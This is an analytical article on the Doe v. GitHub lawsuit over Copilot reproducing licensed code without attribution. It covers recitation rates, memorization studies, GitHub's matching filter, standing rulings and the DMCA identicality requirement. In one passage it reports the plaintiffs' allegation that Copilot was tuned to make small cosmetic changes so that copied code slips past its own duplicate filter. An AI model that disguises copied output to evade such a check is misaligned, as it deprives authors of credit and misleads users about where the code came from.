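The engineer cut the 185 cases to 41 by removing repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code with only one obvious way to write it. These choices took judgment, and GitHub had an interest in a low number, but the company published the data so that others could sort the cases differently.

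The 41 recitations amount to an average of one per user for every ten weeks of using Copilot for Python (the 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 13 weeks). All of them appeared in at least ten files of the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot recited mostly near the beginning of a file, where it had little context. In one case it suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data.

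GitHub's published rate later rose from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. *Group*, an activists' wiki page on LibrePlanet, records that GitHub's website once gave the lower rate, which fits the 473 overlaps. By the time of the lawsuit, GitHub said that about 1 percent of suggestions may contain snippets "longer than ~150 characters" that match the training data. The programmers quote this in the *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2025), without a sample size or a method. A match of 150 characters is probably a little shorter than one of 60 words, but the difference seems too small to explain a tenfold increase. GitHub may have used a newer model, different users or more programming languages for the later figure.

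### What 1 percent means for one author

In GitHub and Microsoft's *Response Brief for Defendants-Appellees GitHub, Inc. and Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the companies stress that 1 percent is not the chance that Copilot will reproduce any given piece of code. It is the share of suggestions that match something among billions of lines. A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that Ada Sample, the invented programmer, has one public repository:

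1. In GitHub's trial, 453,780 suggestions over 396 user-weeks make about 1,150 suggestions per user per week.
2. If 1 percent of these match existing code, each user sees 11 or 12 matches a week.
3. A million users would see about 11.5 million matches a week, or 600 million a year. According to ITPro's article *GitHub*, more than a million developers had activated Copilot a year after its general release, and users accepted about 30 percent of its suggestions. At that rate, 180 million matches a year would end up in someone's project.
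4. Suppose that one match in 10,000 reproduces code from only a single repository, and the rest reproduce common code. That makes 60,000 such matches a year. If they are spread evenly over the 54 million repositories that OpenAI used for Codex, the chance that Copilot reproduces Ada's code in a given year is about 1 in 900.

The total in step 3 is probably too high, because not everyone who activates Copilot uses it every week. But the assumption in step 4 affects the result far more, and no published measurement supports a particular number for it. With one match in 100 instead of one in 10,000, Copilot would reproduce Ada's code about once every nine years. If every match came from a single repository, it would do so eleven times a year.

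An author's risk is small only if Copilot mostly copies common code. GitHub's trial of Copilot suggests that it does, since all 41 recitations came from code found in at least ten files. But 41 is a small sample. Even if 7 percent of recitations came from rarer code, a sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance of including none of them.

### What Copilot returned for the programmers' code

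The lawyers' early textbook examples, such as the `isEven` exercise, did not come from any plaintiff's repository. They fit GitHub's finding that Copilot mostly recites widely copied code. The lawyers also pointed to code from the video game *Quake III* and to a complaint by Tim Davis, a computer science professor at Texas A&M University. Davis, who was not a plaintiff, had said that Copilot emitted "large chunks" of his code. His published examples were 16 to 22 lines long, according to LibrePlanet.

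For the *First Amended Complaint* of June 2023, the plaintiffs' lawyers entered parts of their clients' files into Copilot. They reported results for Does 1, 2 and 5, but not for Does 3 and 4. Large parts of the code and its description are redacted in the public court papers, so outsiders have to rely on what the parties and the judge wrote about it.

| Programmer | Prompt | Output | Alleged difference from the original |
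|---|---|---|---|
| Doe 1 (MIT License) | First 22 of 54 lines, from a function that sets up a game board | 18 lines | A "modified format" of the remaining 32 lines |
| Doe 2 (GPL version 3) | First few lines of a list of chemical compounds in Java, including its name | The rest of the list, in the same order | A few "cosmetic" differences in word choice |
| Doe 5, first example | Blacked out | Blacked out | Blacked out; not an exact copy, according to the defendants |
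| Doe 5, second example | A complete test and the name of the next one | The next test | None, according to the programmers |

Doe 2's list is weak evidence of copying. GitHub and Microsoft (2023) pointed out in their motion to dismiss the amended complaint that a list widely available online has the compounds in the same order. Copilot could have learned the order from that list.

Doe 1's example is harder to assess. The lawyers alleged that certain elements of the output appear in no other source file on GitHub, so Copilot could have learned them only from Doe 1. This would be a strong argument if those elements were arbitrary, such as an odd variable name. But the prompt already contained the name of the game, the layout of the board, and the number and type of pieces, and the companies describe the code as repetitive. A model that had learned the game from other sources might have produced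 much the same code without being trained on Doe 1's file. The elements are blacked out, so the public cannot tell whether they are arbitrary.

The parties disagree about whether Copilot's output in Doe 5's second example was an exact copy. The example consists of tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. The programmers alleged that Copilot completed the test with "a verbatim copy of Doe 5's original code," according to Judge Tigar's January 2024 order. GitHub and Microsoft called the output similar but not identical, and Tigar later treated all the examples as modified copies. Even an exact match might not prove memorization, because tests in the same file often differ only in a name and a value or two. Copilot may have adapted the first test, which was in the prompt.

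The companies also objected that no ordinary user would type 22 lines of Doe 1's code by accident. This is a fair point about how often such outputs occur, since the person most likely to enter that prompt already has a copy of the file. It is a weaker objection to the lawyers' method, because researchers also test for memorization by entering long passages of the training data. On the separate legal question, Tigar decided that an output the programmers had provoked themselves could count as an injury.

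### Tests of other models

In 2023, *CodeIPPrompt* reported that all the coding models and commercial products tested reproduced licensed code when given prompts designed to elicit it. The paper attributed this to the large amount of restrictively licensed code in the training data, some of which ended up there because people label licenses inconsistently online.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested not only whether models reproduced licensed code but also whether they could name the right license. They first needed a way to recognize copying. They asked WizardCoder, an open model whose training data is public, to complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that it had almost certainly never seen. Similar text was not enough to tell the groups apart, since the model sometimes matched an unseen function perfectly. The researchers settled on a stricter standard,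 which they called "striking similarity":

- the original function has more than ten lines and at least three branching points, such as `if` statements;
- the text similarity is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1;
- at least one comment is identical.

Twenty-four of the outputs met this standard, all from functions in the training data. In a further test with two models, 33 outputs met it, again all from training data. Five developers and three lawyers compared these 33 with the originals and, on average, ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

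Xu and colleagues gave 14 models the beginnings of 4,187 widely reused Python functions. The best-performing models produced code strikingly similar to the original in 0.88 to 2.01 percent of their outputs. Most models failed to give the right license for such code when asked, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had any success with code under copyleft licenses such as the GPL. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because the researchers chose widely copied functions, which makes memorization more likely, but also used a standard that leaves out copies that are short or have no comments.

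Newer research separates memorization from coincidence more carefully. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in five programming languages, using up to 5,000 functions of 10 to 50 lines from each dataset. They compared each model with an earlier or less specialized version that had not gone through the training phase being studied, and counted a function as memorized only if the model reproduced it and the comparison version did not.

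By this measure, the models had memorized 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the functions almost word for word. On one set of Python functions, a model with 32 billion parameters produced near-verbatim copies 1.6 percent of the time. Its earlier version had already done so 1.2 percent of the time, so most of those matches did not come from the training phase under study.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for functions that a model had rewritten. They had an AI agent run the original and the model's version on ten inputs, and counted the two as equivalent if at least 80 percent of the results agreed. By this measure, the model had memorized another 0.3 to 3.4 percent of the functions, reproducing their behavior in different text. Such memorization matters to a company that wants to keep an algorithm secret, but it would have helped the programmers less, because copyright protects how an author writes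 a program, not what the program does.

*CodeGenLink* (2025) reports that models readily supply links when asked for the sources of the code they generate, but that few of these links are likely to lead to the true origin. The paper's tool, also called CodeGenLink, instead searches the web for similar code and reads the license it finds there, which works even when the model's training data is secret.

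### The filter and code referencing

The engineer behind GitHub's 2021 study had proposed that Copilot tell users when it quotes existing code and where that code comes from. In July 2022, GitHub introduced a filter called "Suggestions matching public code", which users can set to allow or block such suggestions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes the *Second Amended Complaint*'s description of how the filter worked. Before showing a suggestion, Copilot compares it and the surrounding code with public code on GitHub, in stretches of about 150 characters. If the user has chosen to block matches, Copilot withholds any suggestion for which it finds a match or near match.

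If the user allows suggestions that match existing code, a feature called code referencing can provide details about a match once the user accepts it. It links to a page that lists where the matching code appears and any license GitHub has identified for the repository. To meet the license's attribution condition, the user has to copy the author's name and the license text by hand.

The programmers' lawyers treated the filter as an admission that Copilot produces exact copies. The filter suggests that GitHub expected some exact copies, but doesn't show how many or whose code they would contain. In their opening brief on appeal, the lawyers also suggested that Copilot may be programmed to make small changes to code just before showing it so that it no longer matches the original. Their description of the filter doesn't support this, because the filter withholds suggestions rather than rewriting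 them.

Some copying gets through even when the filter is set to block matches. Ada Sample's `countWords` function is about 130 characters long, so Copilot could reproduce all five lines without reaching the threshold, unless the code around them matched too. The filter also can't find matches with code that isn't public on GitHub, and it doesn't catch code that Copilot has changed substantially. Meeus and colleagues found that a test of textual similarity missed more than 90 percent of the functions that behaved like the original, and a filter that compares text presumably has the same weakness.

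The choice belongs entirely to Copilot's users. An author with a public repository cannot tell GitHub to block suggestions that match it.

Code referencing may also find the wrong license, because people often copy code into their own repositories and put a different license on it. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) cites this "license laundering" as a common problem on the internet. *Quake*'s source code, for example, is under version 2 of the GPL. If someone has republished part of it under the MIT License, a user who follows the link to that copy could keep every notice there and still violate the GPL.

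## Had the programmers been harmed enough to sue?

Tigar and the Ninth Circuit both found that the programmers could sue, even though nobody had shown Copilot giving a plaintiff's code to a stranger. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, a requirement that comes from Article III of the Constitution. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court listed three things that a plaintiff must show:

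1. an injury that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened or is imminent;
2. that the defendant probably caused it;
3. that a court could probably remedy it.

A plaintiff has to show standing for each claim and each remedy. Damages compensate for a past injury, so the plaintiff must already have been injured. An injunction prevents a future injury, so a substantial risk of one can be enough. In a class action, the named plaintiffs need standing of their own. Even if Copilot had reproduced code by a thousand other GitHub users, J. Doe 1 could not have claimed damages on that basis alone.

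### The ruling of May 2023

The programmers' first examples came from textbooks and other people's projects. In his January 2024 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Tigar quotes his earlier conclusion that they had failed to "identify any instance of Copilot reproducing Plaintiffs' licensed code." They therefore could not seek damages, but they could seek an injunction because they had plausibly alleged "at least a substantial risk" that the defendants' programs would reproduce their code in the future.

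Courts have not put a number on a "substantial" risk. No one could have calculated the risk for a single programmer either, because nobody had published how often Copilot copies rare code. The lack of data helped the programmers at this early stage, when the judge gives the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt, but it would hurt them later. The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that general allegations of injury may be enough at the start of a case, but the plaintiff must eventually support them with evidence.

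### The ruling of January 2024

For the amended complaint, the programmers' lawyers prompted Copilot with code by Does 1, 2 and 5 and reported its output. The defendants answered that these three had "manufactured injury to establish evidence of past harm." They relied on *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, a 2013 Supreme Court decision.

The plaintiffs in *Clapper* were Americans whose work involved sensitive conversations with people abroad. They feared the government would listen in under a surveillance law, so they spent money to keep those conversations confidential. They argued that this expense was an injury. The Supreme Court held that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not "certainly impending."

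"This case is not *Clapper*," Tigar wrote. He had already found a substantial risk of future harm, and the remaining question was whether an injury had occurred. Citing two Supreme Court decisions, he said a plaintiff does not have to suffer that injury by accident.

***Federal Election Commission v. Cruz* (2022).** Senator Ted Cruz lent his 2018 campaign $260,000. Federal law let a campaign repay a candidate no more than $250,000 from money it raised after the election. His campaign waited until this limit applied so that he could challenge the law, and he was left $10,000 short. The Supreme Court found that he had standing "even if the injury could be described in some sense as willingly incurred."

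***Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982).** Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, asked a Virginia company about apartments. They were testers, people who pose as customers to find out whether a business discriminates. The company told Coleman several times that it had no vacancies, and told Willis that it had some. Coleman could sue, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, whatever their race. Willis could not sue as a tester, because the company had told him the truth.

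The comparison with testers answers the defendants' main objection well. The company was responsible for lying to Coleman even though she chose to ask the question. Similarly, Doe 1's lawyers chose the prompt, but the defendants had built a product that left out his name and license. The *Clapper* plaintiffs, by contrast, had spent the money themselves and could not show that the government had intercepted anything.

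Does 3 and 4 still had no example of Copilot reproducing their code. Like Willis, they could not point to a wrong that the defendants had done to them personally. Tigar dismissed their request for damages with prejudice, though they could still seek an injunction.

The comparison with Coleman works less well for the injury itself. The company's lie violated Coleman's own right to a truthful answer, so she was injured as soon as she heard it. When Copilot returns `countWords` to Ada Sample without her name, she already knows she wrote the function, and she needs no license to copy it. She loses credit only when another programmer receives it without her name.

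The facts of *TransUnion* make this problem more serious. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put false alerts in the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses seek damages for the alerts. The rest could not, because an alert that stayed in the company's files had not harmed their reputations. An output that only the plaintiffs' lawyers have seen is arguably closer to an alert that stayed in the files. Tigar cited *TransUnion* for the general test but did not discuss this part of the decision.

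The law on testers was also less settled than his short citation of *Havens* suggests. A month earlier, in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, the Supreme Court had declined to clarify it. Deborah Laufer had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites lacked information for disabled guests, without planning to stay at them. The justices dismissed the case as moot because she had dropped her claims.

The defendants also argued that the programmers had given no reason to believe that an ordinary user would enter such prompts, or that anyone would want to copy their code. "Maybe so," Tigar replied, but Article III does not require either. He treated the amount of damages as a separate question, and the point about ordinary users could still hurt the programmers there. If Copilot has shown Doe 1's code only to Doe 1's lawyers, it is hard to see what loss a court would compensate.

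The defendants also pointed out that the programmers' lawyers had not shown that Copilot produced these outputs before the lawsuit began. Standing ordinarily depends on the facts at the time of filing. Tigar reasoned that an amended complaint replaces the original, and that the lawyers had obtained the outputs before they filed the amended one. Does 1, 2 and 5 could therefore seek both damages and an injunction.

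The new examples helped the programmers on standing, but in the same order they cost them the DMCA claim.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The defendants raised standing again when the DMCA claim was appealed. They had already cited it when they urged the Ninth Circuit not to take the case. Against the output theory, they argued in their July 2025 briefs that the mere possibility of Copilot emitting similar code without CMI was not an injury. Against the input theory, they argued that removing CMI during training had not injured the programmers either, and that this part of the claim was moot, meaning that a court could no longer provide a useful remedy.

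The programmers' *Reply of Doe* (2025) responded that the removal of CMI was already a concrete injury and that a court could still remedy it. It also argued that the programmers had shown the risk of future copying with "concrete evidence, not speculation." GitHub's lawyer Christopher Cariello repeated GitHub's objection at the oral argument in February 2026, Courthouse News reported.

The three judges rejected it. According to the court staff's summary at the head of the opinion, they concluded that the programmers had standing to bring the DMCA claim "because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury." Tigar had allowed the programmers to seek an injunction on the same ground in May 2023. Miller also introduces the claim as one about the future. He writes that the programmers believe the tools "may reproduce their code without attribution," and allege that this would be unlawful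 "were that to happen." He mentions the examples of copied code when he describes the complaint.

The staff's summary contains no separate ruling on damages. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion* that a risk of future harm does not by itself support a claim for money if it has not yet caused any harm. But the judges probably did not need to decide the point. By then the programmers' DMCA count asked only for an injunction, so standing for an injunction was enough for that claim. Tigar's ruling that Does 1, 2 and 5 may seek damages still matters for the two contract claims.

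The defendants benefited from losing their argument that the programmers lacked standing. A federal court that finds no standing cannot decide the merits, so if the judges had accepted the argument, they could not have ruled on the meaning of Section 1202(b). Instead, they decided that question against the programmers, setting a precedent that binds every federal trial court in the circuit.

### *Raw Story v. OpenAI*

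In New York, a trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion about standing in another Section 1202(b) case against OpenAI. The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had removed author names, titles and copyright notices from thousands of their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. Like the programmers, they did not claim copyright infringement. But their claim was about removal before training, like the programmers' input theory, and they had no example of ChatGPT reproducing one of their articles.

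Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case on November 7, 2024. She held that removing CMI without distributing the articles was not a concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). This follows the distinction in *TransUnion* between files that a company sends out and files that it keeps. The publishers could not get an injunction either, because she thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles. According to Sookman's *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (2024), no court had previously dismissed a claim about missing CMI for lack of standing.

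Tigar and McMahon applied the same test for an injunction, a substantial risk of future copying. They may have reached different results partly because the products and the evidence differed. The programmers could quote GitHub's own estimate of how often Copilot's suggestions match existing code, while the publishers relied on statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version of ChatGPT. But neither set of figures was about one particular author's work, so Tigar was also more generous to the plaintiffs.

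McMahon's colleague Jed Rakoff disagreed with her about removal during training, finding in a similar suit that the news site The Intercept had standing. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025), he reasoned that the right to keep CMI attached is fairly new, but that an author who loses it suffers "the same kind of harm long recognized in copyright suits." The Supreme Court had asked for this kind of resemblance to a traditional harm in *TransUnion*.

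Raw Story and AlterNet tried to fix their complaint by adding details about how OpenAI had put their articles into its training sets. In April 2025, McMahon refused to allow the new version (Bloomberg Law, *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit*, 2025), and the publishers appealed to the Second Circuit, which covers New York. *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (Keller, 2026) reported that at the argument on March 18, 2026, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether the company's system had copied the articles while removing the CMI.

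The Second Circuit decided the appeal on that question, ruling for the publishers by two votes to one on December 4, 2026. In *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, Faisal (2026) reports that Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, found that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorized copies of their articles in the process of removing the CMI. Courts have long recognized unauthorized copying as an injury. The court set aside McMahon's judgment and sent the case back "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint" (Raw Story, 2026).

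Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the CMI attached. This is a serious objection, because the publishers had sued over the missing names and notices, and leaving those in would not have made the copying authorized. Wesley's reasoning avoids the objection only if the copying was part of the removal. The publishers allege that it was, through text extraction, which pulls the body of an article out of a web page, but they will have to prove it.

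The programmers might have had more trouble with Wesley's argument than the publishers did. Raw Story had not licensed its articles to OpenAI, but the programmers had licensed their code to everyone, and GitHub also claimed permission under its terms of service. To show that the copying was unauthorized, the programmers would have had to show that training broke the conditions of their licenses. The question did not come up in their appeal because the Ninth Circuit treated the input theory as forfeited.

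The two appeals courts' rulings are therefore consistent, because the Ninth Circuit relied on a risk of future injury and the Second Circuit on copying that had allegedly already happened. Raw Story and AlterNet had also argued, as the programmers did in their reply brief, that removing CMI is an injury even if it has no further consequences. The Second Circuit left that question "for another day."

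## Why did the district court dismiss the DMCA claim?

Judge Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim because he found no plausible allegation that Copilot had produced an identical copy of the programmers' code. He had let the main part of the claim go ahead in May 2023. He first required copies to be identical in January 2024, when he dismissed the claim with leave to amend, and he dismissed it with prejudice in June 2024.

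### Removing a notice or leaving it out

Section 1202(b)(1) forbids a person to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI, and the defendants argued that Copilot does neither. They described it as neutral technology that produces code without the notice that stood above the original, which they called "the passive non-inclusion of CMI." Tigar, in the May 2023 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, answered that this "semantic distinction is not meaningful." He relied on four allegations:

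- The programmers' code carried CMI, and the defendants knew that CMI appeared again and again in the training data.
- Copilot at first sometimes produced license texts and copyright notices.
- GitHub then changed Copilot, which mostly stopped producing them.
- The defendants knew that their tools reproduced training code.

Tigar inferred that the defendants had "intentionally designed the programs to remove CMI" from the licensed code that the tools reproduce.

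The third allegation is weaker than the others. The programmers quoted only one explanation from GitHub, that Copilot now needed "a minimum file content" before it made suggestions. GitHub had found that Copilot recited mostly near the beginning of a file, so this change would have reduced all recitation, including of license texts, and need not have been aimed at CMI. A judge has to read the complaint in the plaintiff's favor at this stage, and the programmers' reading was possible, but they would have had trouble proving it.

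"Remove" is also an awkward word for what a language model does. If a user types the first line of Ada Sample's `countWords` function, the most probable next tokens are the rest of the function. Her copyright notice goes above that line, so a model that continues the text would normally not produce it. "Remove" much better describes deleting the notice from a file before training.

But Tigar understood the case to be about output. GitHub and Microsoft later quoted him as saying at the hearing that if the companies had only trained the model, "this case would not be here." He asked the programmers' lawyer whether training alone could violate the attribution requirement of any open-source license, and the lawyer replied, "Perhaps it doesn't."

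The defendants' other objection, about their state of mind, relied on *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision about software that allegedly removed metadata from image files. Those plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that the missing metadata would make it harder to police infringement. The Ninth Circuit required something more specific than "the universal possibility of encouraging infringement," such as a past pattern of conduct that would have put the defendant on notice.

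Tigar pointed out that the plaintiffs in *Stevens* had lost at summary judgment, when a court looks at the evidence. In a complaint, a plaintiff may allege knowledge in general terms. Tigar found it enough that GitHub regularly handled DMCA takedown notices and so knew that people used its site to spread code with missing CMI. This is reasonable for GitHub but less obvious for OpenAI, which did not run the site, and Tigar did not discuss the companies separately. If the claim had survived, *Stevens* would probably have been the programmers' next serious obstacle.

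Tigar also dismissed the rest of the DMCA count. He dismissed the Section 1202(a) claim, about false CMI, without judging its merits, because the programmers' lawyers had not defended it. For Section 1202(b)(2), the programmers had to allege that the defendants distributed CMI that someone had altered. They alleged that the defendants were "asserting and/or implying that Copilot is the author" of their code, but did not identify any such statement or explain why it would count as CMI. They also alleged that Copilot's early notices had sometimes been inaccurate, but gave no example. They had said that Copilot no longer regularly produced notices, which helped their claim under paragraph (1), but for the same reason Tigar saw no sign that it would attach inaccurate notices to their code in the future.

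### The argument left over from the first round

GitHub and Microsoft had made one more argument in their first motion, that Section 1202(b) applies only when CMI is missing from an identical copy of the work. Tigar's May 2023 order does not address it. They raised it again in June 2023, after the programmers had amended their complaint, and supported it in three ways:

1. **The text.** The statute defines CMI as information conveyed "in connection with copies" of a work, which they took to exclude snippets and adaptations.
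2. **The purpose.** According to a 1998 Senate report, Congress wanted CMI to help people track how others use copyrighted works and who owns them.
3. **The consequences.** Without the requirement, a plaintiff could sue over a missing notice on a fragment that copyright might not protect at all. Their example was Doe 2's list of chemical compounds.

The textual point is the weakest of these. The definition describes the information that counts as CMI, and Ada Sample's notice was attached to copies of her file, but the definition does not settle how closely a later copy without the notice must resemble hers. The third point is stronger, although a court could also address it by requiring that the fragment be protectable.

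The companies used "identical" in two senses. They complained that Copilot's output differed in wording from the programmers' code. They also argued that Copilot suggests only short passages, which will "virtually never constitute an identical copy of a work," however exact they are. Ada Sample's file shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that Copilot returns each of the following without her notices on lines 2 to 4:

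| Output | Word-for-word copy? | Copy of the whole work? | Could it infringe copyright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest of the file, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is creative enough |
| Line 10 alone, unchanged | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The whole function, with `trimmed` renamed `cleaned` | No | No | Yes, if the code is creative enough |
| Different code that also counts words | No | No | No |

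Copying a function and renaming one variable is the hard case for the identicality rule. It still counts as copying in an infringement suit, but it falls outside Section 1202(b) in either sense of "identical."

Tigar accepted the argument in the next order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024). He signed it on January 3, 2024, and the public version followed on January 22, the date given in the World Intellectual Property Organization's case summary, *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). He had let the same claims through eight months earlier, so he first had to explain why he could reconsider them. He reasoned that a court may consider a new motion as far as it raises "issues not previously resolved," and he had never resolved this one. He then held that Section 1202(b) claims "require that copies be 'identical,'" but didn't specify which of the two senses he meant.

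### The cases behind the identicality requirement

Tigar did not derive the requirement from the words of the statute. He took it from earlier decisions, none of which bound him.

The oldest case GitHub and Microsoft cited for the requirement was *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a 1999 decision by a federal trial court in California. A photographer had sued the operator of an image search engine that displayed small versions of his pictures. According to a later decision quoted by Vondran Legal, a law firm, the *Kelly* court held that Section 1202(b) covers only the removal of CMI "on a plaintiff's product or original work." That rule concerns where the CMI was and has little to do with how similar the copy is. The programmers' notices were often in the code files themselves.

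***Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn* (2015).** An architecture firm drew plans for a new restaurant. As the Ninth Circuit (2017) recounts, it sued its former client Highway Inn and several other companies for infringing its copyright and for removing its CMI from the plans. Judge Susan Mollway of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against the firm on the CMI claim in her *Order Granting Partial Summary Judgment to Defendants with Respect to Count V*. In January 2015 she refused to reconsider. Tigar cited this refusal because Mollway had observed that the allegedly infringing drawing was "not identical" to the firm's.

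She had other reasons, though. One of the defendants had an implied license to use the plans, so nobody had grounds to know that removing the CMI would help anyone infringe. The firm also had little proof of removal, and a document it cited as evidence of a request to send the plans was just a drawing. The firm would probably have lost even if the two drawings had matched exactly.

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in *Frost-Tsuji Architects v. Highway Inn, Inc.* in 2017, but the judges wrote in a footnote that their ruling "is not precedent" outside a few narrow exceptions. Trial judges may find such a ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

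***Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020)** is the clearest support for the rule. Kirk Kara, a jewelry company, accused a competitor of copying designs covered by its three registered copyrights. According to The IP Law Blog's *District Court Applies Different Requirement for Similarity of Accused and Asserted Works* (2020), Judge Dolly Gee let the infringement claim proceed because the pieces were similar enough, but dismissed the Section 1202 claim because Kirk Kara had not alleged exact copies. Tigar faced the same question on the same kind of motion.

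However, jewelry is a poor comparison for code, because a jeweler who imitates a ring makes a new ring, which never had any CMI to remove. In the later decision quoted by Vondran Legal, which also concerned imitation products, the court gave this reason first, saying that selling knockoffs "does not support an inference that Defendants removed or altered anything" from the original. It then added that the products were not identical.

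In that kind of case, identity is useful evidence. If two files match except for a missing header, someone very likely deleted the header. If one variable has also been renamed, the match is still nearly as good evidence of deletion. But if a court requires identical copies, the renamed variable defeats the claim even when the deletion is obvious.

***Advanta-STAR v. Search Optics* (2023).** Tigar quotes this decision's statement that "no DMCA violation exists where the works are not identical." The plaintiff, an automotive research company, had not plausibly alleged that the defendants distributed identical copies of its "comparison." The decision does apply the rule, but the quoted sentence repeats Gee's wording almost exactly and, according to Tigar's citation, was quoted from an earlier case.

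In June 2024 Tigar added *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a February decision in which another judge of his court had applied the requirement to an AI company, citing *Kirk Kara*. The four decisions on his final list agree, but they offer little independent support for the requirement, because two of them largely follow *Kirk Kara* and *Frost-Tsuji* also had other grounds.

In June, Tigar wrote that case law from courts in the Ninth Circuit "continues to compel" his conclusion, although a federal judge in Texas had ruled the other way. "Compel" is too strong, since one trial judge's decision does not bind another. Tigar was following the common view among trial judges in the region, as many judges would.

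### "Even more often it is a modification"

Once Tigar had adopted the requirement, the DMCA claim failed largely because of the programmers' own complaint. Their lawyers had written in the *First Amended Complaint* that Copilot's output is "often a verbatim copy," but that "even more often it is a modification." They described the output broadly to expand the contract claim, since open-source licenses require attribution for modified code too. But in the same paragraph they also called the modified outputs DMCA violations.

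The lawyers went further, alleging that GitHub had tuned Copilot's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, to produce "small cosmetic variations" as often as possible. The aim, they said, was to let Copilot deliver copied code without triggering its own filter. If this were true, GitHub would benefit from that evasion under the identicality requirement. But the allegation also meant that, by the lawyers' own account, GitHub had designed Copilot to avoid exact copies.

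GitHub and Microsoft replied that the programmers were now trying to make their claim cover code that merely worked the same way as theirs, which copyright does not protect. Tigar agreed that the claim had a "fundamental defect." He noted that the programmers themselves described the outputs for Does 1, 2 and 5 as a "modified format," a "variation" or a functional equivalent of the originals.

The sentence about modifications should not have defeated the claim on its own. If Copilot's output is "often" verbatim, it often includes identical copies, and a plaintiff needs only one violation. But courts give little weight to such a general statement without an example, and Tigar read all the programmers' examples as modifications.

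The programmers' lawyers also cited two decisions against the requirement, and Tigar found that neither was about it:

- In *ICONICS v. Massaro* (2016), a Massachusetts case, the parties disagreed about whether the copyright headers in individual files were CMI when the plaintiff's copyright covered whole programs. Nobody disputed that the defendants had reproduced an identical copy of the plaintiff's file.
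- In *Bounce Exchange v. Zeus Enterprises* (2015), a New York case, the question was whether two terms in the plaintiff's source code were CMI. The court held that they were, because they were short forms of the author's name.

Tigar was right that a court does not reject a requirement by deciding a case in which nobody raised it. *ICONICS* might still have helped the programmers with the second sense of "identical," since the copying there concerned a file and the copyright covered a larger program. Tigar did not address this.

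He thought it unlikely that new facts could save the claim, but gave the programmers 21 days to try, "out of abundance of caution."

### What the programmers added

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed the second amended complaint on January 25, three days after the public version of the order appeared. In response to the ruling, the lawyers changed "verbatim copy" to "verbatim, i.e., identical copy" and described the modified outputs only as "license breaches," no longer as DMCA violations. They kept the words "even more often it is a modification."

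The plaintiffs also asked Judge Tigar in February to let them seek reconsideration of the January order. He called for responses from the defendants and then denied the request. His final decision on the claim was the June 24, 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The order became public after the parties agreed that nothing in it needed redacting, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

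Tigar needed only one of the defendants' several grounds for dismissal. The examples of output for Does 1, 2 and 5 had not changed since the last complaint, so he again found that none was identical. That left the new complaint's two main additions, about Copilot's duplication filter and the study of memorization by Carlini and colleagues.

The lawyers had already mentioned the filter in the previous complaint, where they called it "essentially worthless" because it ignored modified code. They kept that remark and added several paragraphs arguing that the filter proved Copilot could produce exact copies and that users who allowed matches would receive some.

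Tigar gave two reasons, both taken from GitHub's briefs. First, the programmers had not explained why Copilot would produce verbatim copies in "its normal operation," or why such copies would be more than "short and common boilerplate functions." Second, a filter for matches in general did not make Copilot more likely to match these particular programmers' code.

The second answer is convincing, because most of the copying that GitHub examined involved widely repeated code. The first is harder to reconcile with Tigar's earlier order. The complaint quoted GitHub's estimate that about 1 percent of suggestions may contain matching code, which describes normal operation. In May 2023, Tigar relied on that figure to find a "realistic danger" that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' code. When the defendants wanted to know what the code did and how likely a user was to prompt for it, he wrote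 that they "ask too much of Plaintiffs at the pleading stage," because only the companies knew how the tools worked.

The two rulings are technically consistent, because the programmers needed to show only a risk of reproduction for standing, even if the copy was inexact. But the 1 percent figure is about matching text, so it supports a risk of exact copies at least as well as a risk of loose ones. Tigar did not discuss the figure in the DMCA analysis of his June 2024 order.

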